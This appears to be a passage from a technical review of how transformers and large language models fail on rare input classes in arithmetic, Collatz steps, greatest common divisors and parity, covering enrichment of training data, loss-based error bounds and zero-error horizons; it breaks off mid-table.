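Some evidence that seems to be about carries is largely about the length of the numbers. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* reports that a model that learned to add numbers of up to five digits got 57% of 20-digit sums right.

Its errors were concentrated on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, but this is weak evidence that carries caused them. About 98.5% of random 20-digit sums fit that description, so most errors would fit it even if carries had nothing to do with the failure. The paper's more useful breakdown of accuracy by number of carries shows that going beyond three carries, or beyond two in a row, made no further difference. The Neural GPU's failures, by contrast, depended strongly on how far a carry had to travel.

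Consecutive carries also need not form a chain. In 999 + 999, each column would carry even without a carry from the column to its right. When the model was wrong, it usually got only a few digits wrong, mostly in the first two positions of the answer. Those digits are the last that a carry from further right can reach, but the model also never had to fill those positions during training.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a design that keeps a running state, which can hold a carry and update it column by column. Both were trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits. The standard transformer's accuracy fell to 0% on 100-digit sums, while the new design learned the exact rule for addition. The paper attributes the transformer's failure to carries over long distances. But if the test sums were random, only about 4% of them contained a carry that passed through three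 or more columns. Long carries therefore cannot account for a score of zero, and the transformer must have had a more general problem with longer inputs.

### Models that mostly get carries right

*Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Separate six-layer transformers, larger than the model Quirke and Barez studied, learned to add two, three or four numbers between 0 and 999. Three special tests then used kinds of sums that random sampling rarely produces.

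| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers with the same first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

These scores show that transformers do not generally fail on sums with many carries. Accuracy fell as the number of operands grew. This may be only partly because the task gets harder, since with four numbers a column can carry up to 3 instead of 1. The tests used models with at least 97% accuracy on ordinary sums, so a four-number model could already have been getting up to 3% of them wrong. The models also chose their output digits with some randomness, which can cause more errors.

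The last row of the table comes closest to testing carry chains. In a sum such as 445 + 555 = 1000, a carry has to cross two columns whose digits add up to 9. In 890 + 109 = 999, every column adds up to 9 and the model must not carry. With two numbers, the error rate on this test was 1.97%, against 0.01% on the test with the largest carries, where every column has a carry.

These results have limited bearing on rare carry chains because the numbers have only three digits, so even the longest chain is fairly common. When two three-digit numbers are added, a carry starts in the units column and crosses both other columns in 0.45% of random sums, or about 4,500 times in a million training examples. Sums of ten-digit numbers can contain chains millions of times rarer.

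The models also wrote their answers with the units first, so when they needed a carry, they could work it out using the digits they had already written to its right. The network that Quirke and Barez studied had to find the carry before writing anything. A closer test of rare chains would use longer numbers, random training data and answers that start with the leading digit.

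## Collatz steps, common divisors and parity

Experiments on three other tasks with exact rules suggest that the pattern of failure seen on long carries extends beyond addition. The evidence is strong for Collatz steps and common divisors, and weaker for parity.

### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence can start from any positive whole number. If the current number c is odd, the next one is (3c + 1)/2, and if c is even, the next one is c/2. Starting from an odd number n, the *long Collatz step* applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Let k be the number of times it applies the odd rule and k′ the number of halvings. For example, 7 goes to 11, 17 and 26, then to 13, so k = 3, k′ = 1 and the answer is 13. In general the answer is

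$$\kappa(n)=\frac{(3/2)^{k}(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

A program for this function needs two loops, and n determines how many times each one runs. The first length, k, is the number of 1s at the right-hand end of n in binary (7 is 111). Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n fix both lengths, and that over all odd numbers

$$P(k=a,\,k'=b)=2^{-(a+b)}.$$

Long loops are therefore rare in much the same way as long carries, because each extra pass halves the probability.

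Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers below a trillion, and regularly measured exact-match accuracy on 100,000 random inputs. The base matters because the network receives only digits as input. Each base-32 digit stands for exactly five binary digits, so the loop lengths are apparent from the last few digits in base 32 but not from the digits in base 11.

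Accuracy rose in jumps, and networks in different bases stopped at the same levels. Each jump came when a network began to distinguish inputs by one more binary digit. Suppose that a network can use only the last m binary digits of n, and assumes the shortest loops that those digits allow. Its accuracy should then be

$$1-\frac{2m+1}{2^{m+1}}.$$

This matches the final accuracy of nearly all the odd-base networks:

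| Binary digits used | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Odd bases at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 3 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 11 |
| 3 | 56.3% | 55.4% to 56.9% | eight bases |
| 4 | 71.9% | 70.2% to 71.7% | eleven bases |
| 5 | 82.8% | 81.9% to 82.6% | 9, 15, 17 and 45 |
| 6 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 33 |

Only bases 43 and 57 finished between levels.

The wrong answers fit the same account. When k is 1, the base-27 network can handle up to three halvings. If an input needs more, the network almost always answers as if three were enough. The correct sequence from 53 is 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, but this procedure stops at 10. The base-26 network can handle k up to 6. Its test contained 1,545 inputs with a larger k, close to the 1,563 that theory predicts. The network got every one wrong, usually by answering as if k were 6 and k′ were 1. Like the addition network that looks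 back only two columns, these networks follow a procedure that works only up to a fixed limit.

### What the 99.7% networks get wrong

The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, reached 99.7% accuracy. In base 32, the errors were concentrated on inputs with k of 9 or more. The network was wrong on every test input with k above 9, and these inputs account for 212 of its 265 errors. Inputs with k = 9 account for another 39.

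The probability that k exceeds 9 is 1/512, so a test of 100,000 should contain about 195 such inputs. The observed 212 is consistent with chance. These inputs are the numbers one less than a multiple of 1,024, such as 1,023 and 2,047, and nearly a billion of them are below a trillion. A random test of ordinary size will include some, so the average shows that the network makes errors, but not that 80% of the errors belong to one class.

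In base 24, the network always failed when k was 11 or more and got 43% right when k was 10. In that borderline group, it was right on 41 of 55 inputs that needed one halving, 5 of 31 that needed two, and none that needed more. (The paper gives these counts for k = 9, but they are about half as large as they should be for k = 9, and they reproduce the 43% reported for k = 10.)

Most of these errors are small. In base 32, 93% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the right one. On average, about half their digits were correct, mostly at the beginning and end of the number. A wrong loop length would have caused a much larger error, since omitting one halving doubles the answer and omitting one use of the odd rule reduces it by about a third. The best networks therefore seem to find the right loop lengths and then fail to complete the arithmetic.

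Two further experiments support this reading. Networks trained only to output k and k′ scored 100% in base 32. Networks trained to compute only the first loop still failed on long loops, and the best handled k up to 9. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the loops are the difficulty, not the arithmetic, but this conclusion fits their weaker networks better than their best ones.

They also trained on more of the rare inputs by making every k from 1 to 16 equally common. Accuracy fell to about 1% or less for odd-base networks and from 99.8% to 93.9% for base 32, but rose to 100% for bases 24 and 48. The new training data contained no input with k above 16, and a random test of 100,000 inputs contains only one or two, so a network could fail on all of them and still score 100% after rounding.

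### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, such as 4 for 8 and 12. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find it for random pairs of numbers up to a million. A random pair has greatest common divisor g with probability

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 g^2},$$

which is 61% for g = 1 but only about 1 in 4,100 for g = 50.

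Charton measured each network's accuracy on random pairs and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could identify, using a test set in which each divisor was equally common. The best network in the basic experiment, which used base 420, got 96.8% of random pairs right but could identify only 38 of the 100 divisors. In base 10, the figures were 84.7% and 13.

Three rules explain nearly all the answers:

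- The network gives the same answer to almost every pair that has the same greatest common divisor.
- It is right only when that divisor is a product of primes that divide the base, and only up to certain powers.
- Otherwise, it gives the largest divisor that it can identify and that also divides the true answer.

In base 10, the network can identify a greatest common divisor if it is the product of a number from the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and a number from the set {1, 5, 25}. It answers 10 when the correct answer is 30, and 1 when the correct answer is 7. The last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by 2, 5 and their products, so the network can do this without Euclid's algorithm, the standard method. Adding up the probabilities of the 13 divisors it can identify gives an expected accuracy of 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%.

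As with the Collatz step, the networks learned whole classes of inputs suddenly. One base-1,000 network's training loss did not improve for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples. Its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% in five rounds.

Changing the training distribution helped far more with common divisors than with Collatz steps. Charton made small numbers more common, so that one-digit numbers appeared as often as six-digit ones. In base 10, the number of divisors identified rose from 13 to 48. This change left the frequency of each divisor unchanged, so the gain came from easier examples, not from more examples of rare answers. Making large divisors more common as well raised the best result in any base from 73 divisors to 91.

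In base 1,000, the second change raised the number of divisors identified from 71 to 91, but average accuracy on random pairs fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. A developer who chose between the two networks by average accuracy would pick the one that fails on more divisors.

### Parity and the number of 1s

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a network that ignores even one bit is right on only half of all random strings. A network that adds numbers, however, can ignore columns far from the digit it is computing and still get nearly every random sum right.

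A parity network can also fail on a rare class if it counts the 1s and then recalls whether that count is even, having learned this only for counts that are common in training. A random 100-bit string has 50 ones on average. Only about one string in 31,000 has fewer than 30 or more than 70, and about one in 1.8 billion has 20 or fewer. But in a data source where only a tenth of the bits are 1s, more than 99.9% of strings have 20 or fewer.

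*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the team that studied flip-flops, reports this kind of failure. The team trained transformers to give the parity after each bit of a random 100-bit string. The best networks were more than 99% accurate on new random strings, but accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half. Recurrent networks stayed perfect, as did transformers trained to write out intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers that failed may be counting the 1s. They found that accuracy did depend on the number of 1s, but they did not establish that the networks count.

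The evidence that parity networks hide failures on a rare class rests mainly on this experiment, whereas several studies of addition measure carries directly. Most other recent work asks whether a network learns parity at all. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) constructs a network with one hidden layer that computes the parity of s bits exactly using s + 1 hidden units, so even a small network can represent the rule. Training may still not find it. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that success can depend on how developers choose the starting weights. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that training runs on the parity of four bits split into two groups by final accuracy. That is a difference between runs, not between classes of input. (Large language models make parity errors too, GPT-5.2 among them, but outsiders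 cannot tell which strings are rare in their training data.)

### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

The *sensitivity* of a function on a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer. The average sensitivity over all n-bit strings is n for parity, roughly proportional to √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, link this to how precisely training must set the weights. They measure how much the output changes, on average, after a small random change to the weights:

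$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_{\theta}(x)\big)^2,$$

where T is the network's output (1 or −1), θ its weights and Δ a random change of size ρ. They prove that for very long strings this quantity is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, however small ρ is. The bound is close to 1 for parity and close to 0 for the other two functions. A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore stops doing so after a tiny change to its weights, which makes such weights hard for training to find.

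In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, parity networks became more fragile as the strings got longer, while networks for the less sensitive functions showed little change. Writing out the parity after each bit removes the difficulty, because each step then depends only on the previous parity and one new bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication as another task whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

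This theory mainly predicts that a transformer will fail to learn parity on long strings, which an ordinary test would reveal. Another experiment by Hahn and Rofin bears more directly on rare classes. They generated random rules for labelling 10-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained networks' labels for all 1,024 strings were less sensitive than the true rule. A transformer may therefore tend to fill gaps in its training data with answers that depend on too few bits. That would fit the failure on long carries, since the units digits affect the leading digit of a sum only when a carry passes through every digit between them. But the theorem covers only functions with a single output, and Hahn and Rofin did not test addition.

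*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result closer to hidden failure. For all sufficiently long inputs, almost every transformer with random weights has some strings where flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged. Each flip changes the parity, so the network must be wrong, or not confident enough to count as right, on the original string or on the strings one flip away. The number of such strings guaranteed by the theorem grows only as a power of the length, while the total number of strings doubles with every extra bit, so the guaranteed errors could be far too rare for random tests to find.

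The proof does not cover trained weights, and it gives no length at which the errors must begin. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that tests at moderate lengths may not show these errors. The transformers they trained on parity did worse than the theorem requires and did not reproduce parity's sensitivity even approximately.

### Many parity tasks under one average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, combined 500 parity tasks into one dataset. Each input has 100 random bits and a label that selects a task, and each task asks for the parity of its own three bits. The tasks have unequal frequencies, with the i-th most common appearing in proportion to

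$$i^{-1.4}.$$

The most common task therefore appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

The loss on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common task to the rarest, so the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks with more training data learned more tasks, again roughly in that order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measured the same smoothing on a related set of parity tasks, where the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical fall on a single task.

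Michaud and colleagues also propose a formula for how fast the average loss falls as networks and training grow, but its details are less well supported. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the parity experiment with different settings of the training method, and none gave exactly the predicted rates.

The sudden learning of separate tasks does not depend on that formula, and it shows how many unlearned tasks a good average can hide. With these frequencies, a network that had learned the 400 most common tasks and guessed on the other 100 would still get about 99.7% of random inputs right.

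## Whether more rare examples in training remove the failures

Networks tend to learn common cases first and may never learn the rarest ones. A developer who knows which cases are rare can make them common in training, and in some experiments this removed almost all the errors. In others it helped little, because the network was too small or had learned a poor procedure that extra examples did not change.

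### A memory of one bit

The most direct test of adding more rare examples to training uses the flip-flop task of Liu and colleagues, in which a network must report the last bit written to a one-bit memory. Ignore instructions also come with bits but don't change the memory. For example, after write 0, ignore 1 and ignore 0, the network should output 0 when it is told to read.

Every string had 256 instructions, starting with a write and ending with a read. In the training strings, the instructions in between were about 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads, in random order. The researchers measured errors on two other kinds of string. Sparse strings had about 98% ignores, so the network often had to hold a bit for a long time. Dense strings had only about 10% ignores, so the stored bit kept changing.

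Both kinds have the same length and format as the training strings, and random training data could contain any of them but hardly ever does. In the training distribution, the chance that the 50 instructions before a read are all ignores is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, compared with 36% in the sparse distribution. For 100 ignores in a row, the chances are about 1 in 5 billion and 13%.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers on this task, with at least 25 seeds for each configuration and 500 for the baseline, a six-layer network with 19 million weights. Transformers that seemed perfect on new strings from the training distribution could still make scattered errors on sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between seeds, and even during a single training run. A one-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs with a twentieth of the training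 examples.

The researchers then trained the baseline transformer on an equal mixture of strings with 90%, 98% and 10% ignores. This reduced errors far more than any other change, and in 6 of 25 runs they found no errors. Larger networks, longer training and more of the ordinary strings also helped, but by orders of magnitude less, and they sometimes reduced errors on sparse strings while increasing them on dense ones.

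They also tried many forms of regularisation, changes to training that discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns. On sparse strings, the best results came from randomly blanking half of the numbers that represent each symbol, and from penalising attention that spreads over many positions. On dense strings, the best results came from fixing the codes that mark each symbol's position instead of letting the network learn them. Some of these changes cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably brought it to zero.

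After training on rarer strings, 19 of the 25 runs still made some errors, although Liu and colleagues conclude that this training works "perfectly". The test strings also came from distributions that were now part of the training data. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn these kinds of string once it sees enough of them, but it doesn't show how the same network would do on a third kind.

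The LSTM's perfect record also shows that the ordinary training strings contained enough information for one design to learn the rule exactly. Whether the data are missing a class of inputs therefore depends partly on the network, because different designs generalize differently from the same strings.

### How attention can fetch the wrong bit

A single attention head can look back to the latest write and copy its bit, and Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the whole task. They discuss several ways a trained network might still fail.

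Looking back only a fixed number of symbols, as the small addition network does with two columns, would not explain all the transformers' errors. It would explain errors on sparse strings, but not those on dense strings, where the last write is usually close by. A network with this limit would also have to guess whenever the last write was out of range, but the transformers got most reads in sparse strings right.

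A second idea concerns how attention divides its weight. The head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that the correct position scores higher than each of the other T − 1 positions by a gap g. Its share is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-g}}.$$

With a gap of g = 5, the correct position gets 94% of the attention weight among 10 positions but only 23% among 512. Limits on the size of the model's parameters also limit the gap, so in a long enough string the correct bit gets only a small share of the attention weight.

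Sharper attention does not fully solve the problem, because the head must also pick the latest of many writes. In a simplified one-layer model, Liu and colleagues prove that a head can put nearly all its attention on the wrong position unless its weights satisfy an exact condition. They also saw this kind of error in practice, when one network with sharpened attention attended to a write near the start of the string and missed a later one.

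These mechanisms are still partly conjecture for the full-size networks, whose attention patterns were complex and redundant, but they may explain why the errors look scattered. A failure depends on small differences between attention scores, which vary with the whole string, so it need not follow a simple rule such as "wrong after 50 ignores".

### Enrichment in addition and subtraction

Quirke, Neo and Barez's study of addition and subtraction covered 46 small transformers by 2026, up from 21 in an early version, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024). The researchers enriched 60% of the training data with known rare cases, and 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than 10 errors per million test questions.

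Subtraction needed its own list of rare cases. A column must borrow from its neighbour when its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and it passes a borrow along when the two digits are equal. For random digits, these cases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.1, the same as for producing and passing on a carry in addition, so long chains of borrows are as rare as long chains of carries. Computing 100000 − 1 requires such a chain, because the borrow passes through every zero.

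Adding more rare examples to training did not by itself lower the one-layer network's final loss. Raising the number of attention heads from three to four or five did not lower it either, nor did lengthening the question's ending to give the network more steps before its first answer digit. A two-layer network with only two heads also failed. The smallest network that substantially reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each.

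More layers did not guarantee success. Two networks for six-digit subtraction that differed only in their random seed made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. Both had the same training recipe and size, so the worse result cannot be due to a lack of rare cases in the recipe or to a network too small for the task.

### What a million test questions covered

The meaning of "no errors" depends on how Quirke and colleagues chose the million questions, which they do not report. The questions were probably random. Their one-layer network made 12,621 errors, close to the 13,500 expected on random sums if it looks back two columns, as earlier work on its circuit found. If 60% of the test questions had been enriched with long carries, it should have made far more errors.

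That makes the frequency of long carries important. The paper's figure of about 3 in 10,000 for the deepest cascades in ten-digit addition is far too high for a carry through every column, and the matching table for five-digit sums explains where it comes from. The table lists six classes, with frequencies of about 5%, 21%, 34%, 28%, 11% and 2%. These are the probabilities that 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 columns have digits adding up to 10 or more:

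$$\binom{5}{j}\,0.45^{\,j}\,0.55^{\,5-j}.$$

For ten digits, the chance that all ten columns add up to 10 or more is 0.45¹⁰, or 3.4 in 10,000, which matches the published figure. So the figure is for sums in which every column produces a carry by itself, such as 9999999999 + 9999999999. But in the table's example for the deepest class, 11111 + 88889, only the units column produces a carry by itself, and that carry passes through four columns that add up to 9.

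A million random questions test short numbers much more thoroughly than long ones:

| Digits in each number | Expected chains through 5 or more further columns | Expected chains through 7 or more further columns | Expected carries from the units through every other column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | impossible | 45 |
| 6 | 4.5 | impossible | 4.5 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 0.14 | 0.00045 |
| 14 | 40.5 | 0.32 | 0.000000045 |

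If a network makes no errors on a million random five-digit sums, that is good evidence that it handles carries of every possible length. For ten-digit sums, the same result is good evidence only for carries that pass through up to about five further columns. A ten-digit network that failed whenever a carry passed through seven or more further columns would still have an 87% chance of making no errors on the test.

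Quirke and colleagues also wrote test questions by hand to cover all the edge cases they knew of, and kept them out of training. The evidence that their ten-digit networks can handle the longest carries comes from those questions and from the circuits inside the networks.

### Similar losses, very different error rates

Since enrichment gives rare cases more weight in the training loss, a very low loss on enriched data might seem to guarantee that they have been dealt with. Two rows in the tables of Quirke and colleagues show otherwise. A network for 14-digit addition finished with a training loss of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and made 199 errors per million. A network for six-digit subtraction had a slightly higher loss, 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, and made 2. (An earlier version of the table lists the subtraction network with none, a difference that chance could easily produce.)

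The longer numbers explain only a small part of the 100-fold difference in error rates. A random 14-digit sum is five times as likely as a six-digit subtraction to contain a chain through four or more further columns, and nine times as likely to contain one through five or more.

Loss does limit the error rate if both come from the same distribution of questions. A network that writes the most probable symbol at each step can give a wrong answer only if it assigned some correct symbol a probability of one half or less. The loss on that symbol is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If an answer has m symbols and the average loss per symbol is L, the share of wrong answers is at most

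$$\frac{mL}{\ln 2}.$$

In these networks an answer has a sign and one digit more than the numbers in the question, so m is 8 for the subtraction network and 16 for the addition network. The subtraction network made 2 errors, well below its limit of 67 per million. The addition network made 199 errors, and its limit is 127 per million. That excess is too large for chance to explain, so the published loss cannot be the addition network's average loss on the test questions.

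One possible reason is that the published figure comes from only the last batch or two of training, which would usually contain no failures. Each batch had 64 questions, so at 199 errors per million, only about one batch of random questions in 80 contains a failure.

Alternatively, the network may have handled the enriched questions almost perfectly and made its errors on the rest. Random questions make up only 40% of the training average, so their errors need not add more than about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to it, which is compatible with the published loss. The remaining failures would then lie mostly outside the classes that the researchers had thought to enrich.

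An earlier version of the tables includes another pair of networks that learned both addition and subtraction, one with eight-digit numbers and the other with 11-digit numbers. Their losses were 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, and they made similar numbers of subtraction errors, 1,196 and 1,120 per million. But the eight-digit network made 50 addition errors per million, while the 11-digit network made 11,066. Only 20% of the training batches were addition, so addition errors had less effect on the average loss.

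To find out whether adding rare examples has worked, a developer needs to measure the error rate separately for each class, using questions that were not in the training data.

### Missing data, too little capacity or a poor solution

The experiments so far point to different causes of failure, and changing one thing at a time can separate them. If the same network succeeds once it gets more rare examples, the cause was too few of them in the training data, as it largely was for the flip-flop transformers. If extra examples do not help but a larger network does, the cause was probably too little capacity, as with one-layer addition, although training may have missed good weights for the smaller network. If a network of the same size can learn the task from the same questions under a different training method, the original training must have produced a poor solution.

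Multiplication is the best example of a poor solution. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with each number written units digit first. A network trained the standard way, on only questions and answers, got about 1% of new products right. Another network of the same size first saw every step of the working, and the researchers then removed a few symbols of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100% right.

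Accuracy on the training examples helps identify the cause. A network that lacks data typically does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. The standard network, however, got only about 1% of its training examples right, and neither training it longer, for 60 passes through the data, nor using a 12-layer network improved the result. Bai and colleagues cite other work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%, so their comparison of two small networks does not rule out a benefit from scale.

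The loss on each digit shows where training got stuck. The network soon learned the first two digits from the right and the leading digit, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, although by then they were the only remaining source of training signal. These middle digits depend on many products at once. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running value for answer digit k is

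$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor ,$$

and the answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ. For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, 10 and 4, which give 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right needs four new products as well as the carry from everything before it.

Bai and colleagues then changed only the loss, adding a term that trained the two-layer network to represent ĉₖ internally while it wrote each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%, with no written working at any stage. The network therefore had enough capacity for the task, and the questions contained enough information, but ordinary training did not lead it to the right intermediate step.

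Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes that step hard to find. Bai and colleagues blame the long-range dependencies in multiplication, where an answer digit depends on digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these dependencies come from writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 weights is enough. On either account, more examples of the same kind would not be the natural remedy.

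This network shows that training can stop at a partial procedure even with enough data and capacity. Its failure isn't hidden, because it gets nearly every product wrong and any ordinary test would reveal that. But the same thing could happen on a rare class of inputs, where the average would hide it. The two subtraction networks that differed only in their seed suggest that this does happen, as does the work on Collatz steps, where making long loops as common as short ones left most networks no better or much worse.

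These causes can also combine. Adding more examples with long carries to the training data may have extended the Neural GPU's range, but the model still did not learn a rule that works at every length.

### Someone has to know the class first

All the successful cases of enrichment relied on knowledge of the task. Quirke and colleagues had the rules of addition and the mistakes of their early networks to guide them. Mistakes help only while tests still find them, and a million random sums may contain none of the longest carries.

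It is easier to make the training data more varied without aiming at a particular failure. Liu and colleagues did something close to this by changing the share of ignore instructions, which didn't require listing the strings on which their networks failed. Charton only made small numbers more common, and the best result rose from 38 to 73 of the first 100 common divisors.

Variety of the wrong kind may leave a rare class as rare as before, and addition is a good example. Suppose that a developer keeps one number uniformly random and draws the other independently from any distribution at all, such as small numbers, round numbers or prices from a shop. Whatever digit the second number has in a column, exactly one of the ten equally likely digits in the first brings the total to 9. So the chance that a column passes on a carry is still

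$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{10}.$$

The chance that a given column produces a carry is at most 0.9, which occurs when the second number has a 9 there. So however the developer varies the second number, the probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next k is at most 0.9 × 10⁻ᵏ, only twice the probability for two random numbers. To make long chains common, the developer has to choose the digits of both numbers so that they often add up to 9, and only someone who already understands carrying would have a reason to do that.

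## Whether large language models have the same gaps

Tests up to early 2026 suggest that size and general training shrink the gaps in large language models but do not eliminate them, at least when the model must answer without showing any working. Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and each learned one kind of task. A large language model has billions of weights and learns from an enormous range of text, so it might learn the rare cases of arithmetic even if nobody targeted them in training.

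Outsiders can test whether a large language model that is accurate overall is wrong on particular simple inputs, but they cannot tell which inputs were rare in its training data.

### How far GPT-5.2 gets without an error

A model's zero-error horizon is the size up to which it makes no mistakes. To measure it, an evaluator fixes the model and the prompt and always takes the most probable output. In January 2026, Sato reported horizons for the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For multiplication, the instruction was "Answer with only the integer" and the input had the form 127*82=.

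| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | First failure found | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger of the two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10414 | 10314 |
| Parity of a bit string | Number of bits | 4 | 11000 | 0 (even) | 1 (odd) |
| Whether parentheses balance | Number of characters | 10 | A nested string of 11 characters | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours for a graph, with no two joined points alike | Number of points | 4 | Five points with lines 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

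GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Its first wrong answer was 10314 for 127 × 82, where the correct answer is 10414. Dropping a carry in long multiplication would produce the same error. The last step is to add 254 and 10160, where the tens column is 5 + 6 and carries 1 into the hundreds. Leaving out that carry gives 10314. One example cannot establish that the model multiplies this way.

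If that was the only mistake among the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127, a test of 1,000 chosen at random would have missed it 94% of the time. The parity failure is different, because there are only 32 strings of five bits and almost any test of short strings would include 11000. It shows that a capable model can fail on a trivial input, but not that a good average hid the failure.

The parentheses task shows that the horizon can be a stricter measure than accuracy. Only 64 of the 2,046 strings of up to ten characters balance, so a model that always answered "no" would score 97% on them. Its horizon would be only 1, because it would get the two-character string "()" wrong. GPT-5.2 recognised all 64 balanced strings, but the string it got wrong cannot balance because it has an odd number of characters.

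### Equal accuracy with different horizons

Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. The last column of the table gives the range of horizons across five wordings of the prompt.

| Weights | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Horizon, main prompt | Horizon, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 55.0% | 0 | 0 to 10 |
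| 1.5 billion | 2,360 | 75.9% | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| 3 billion | 2,032 | 79.3% | 15 | 9 to 15 |
| 7 billion | 668 | 93.2% | 22 | 21 to 22 |
| 14 billion | 287 | 97.1% | 26 | 26 to 43 |
| 32 billion | 140 | 98.6% | 33 | 33 to 46 |
| 72 billion | 141 | 98.6% | 42 | 40 to 45 |

Larger models made far fewer errors, but the models with 32 and 72 billion weights had the same accuracy. Their horizons differed, at 33 and 42.

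The difference depends partly on the prompt. With a prompt that described the model as a calculator, the 32-billion-parameter model had a horizon of 46 and the 72-billion-parameter model had one of 40. Averaged over the five prompts, the horizons were 35.6 for the smaller model and 42.0 for the larger. Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result in safety-critical work.

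Both horizons are much higher than they would be if the errors were scattered at random. With 141 errors placed at random among the 9,801 products, there would be an even chance of at least one among the 49 products up to 7 × 7. The large models' errors must therefore be concentrated among the larger products.

The type of error also changes with model size. The smallest model answers 2 to 1 × 1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model answers 42 to 1 × 21. In the 72-billion-parameter model, 90% of wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 no greater than 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. Larger models also have a greater relative disadvantage on products that involve a carry. Sato concludes that small models mostly recall products they have seen, while larger ones increasingly apply the rules of multiplication and sometimes make mistakes in applying them.

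Another piece of evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Sato correlated each model's correctness on a product with how often that product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. But the largest model gets only 1.4% of answers wrong, so its correlation cannot exceed about 0.2, while the limit for the smallest model is about 0.86. As a share of these limits, the correlation fell only from about 31% to 18%.

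If Sato is right about the shift, larger models become more like the small networks trained on arithmetic, in that their remaining errors occur on a recognisable class of harder problems where a mostly correct procedure fails.

### Looking one digit ahead

Like the small addition networks, a language model that writes a sum from left to right needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models predict the carry from only the next column to the right, and guess when that column's digits don't settle it.

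When two numbers are added, the digits in a column are enough to tell whether a 1 is carried into the column on its left, unless they add up to 9. The published version of the paper, from November 2025, tests this on three models that write numbers one digit at a time. There were 100 questions for each type of three-digit sum, and the table gives the share of hundreds digits that were correct.

| Type of sum | Example | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
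|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
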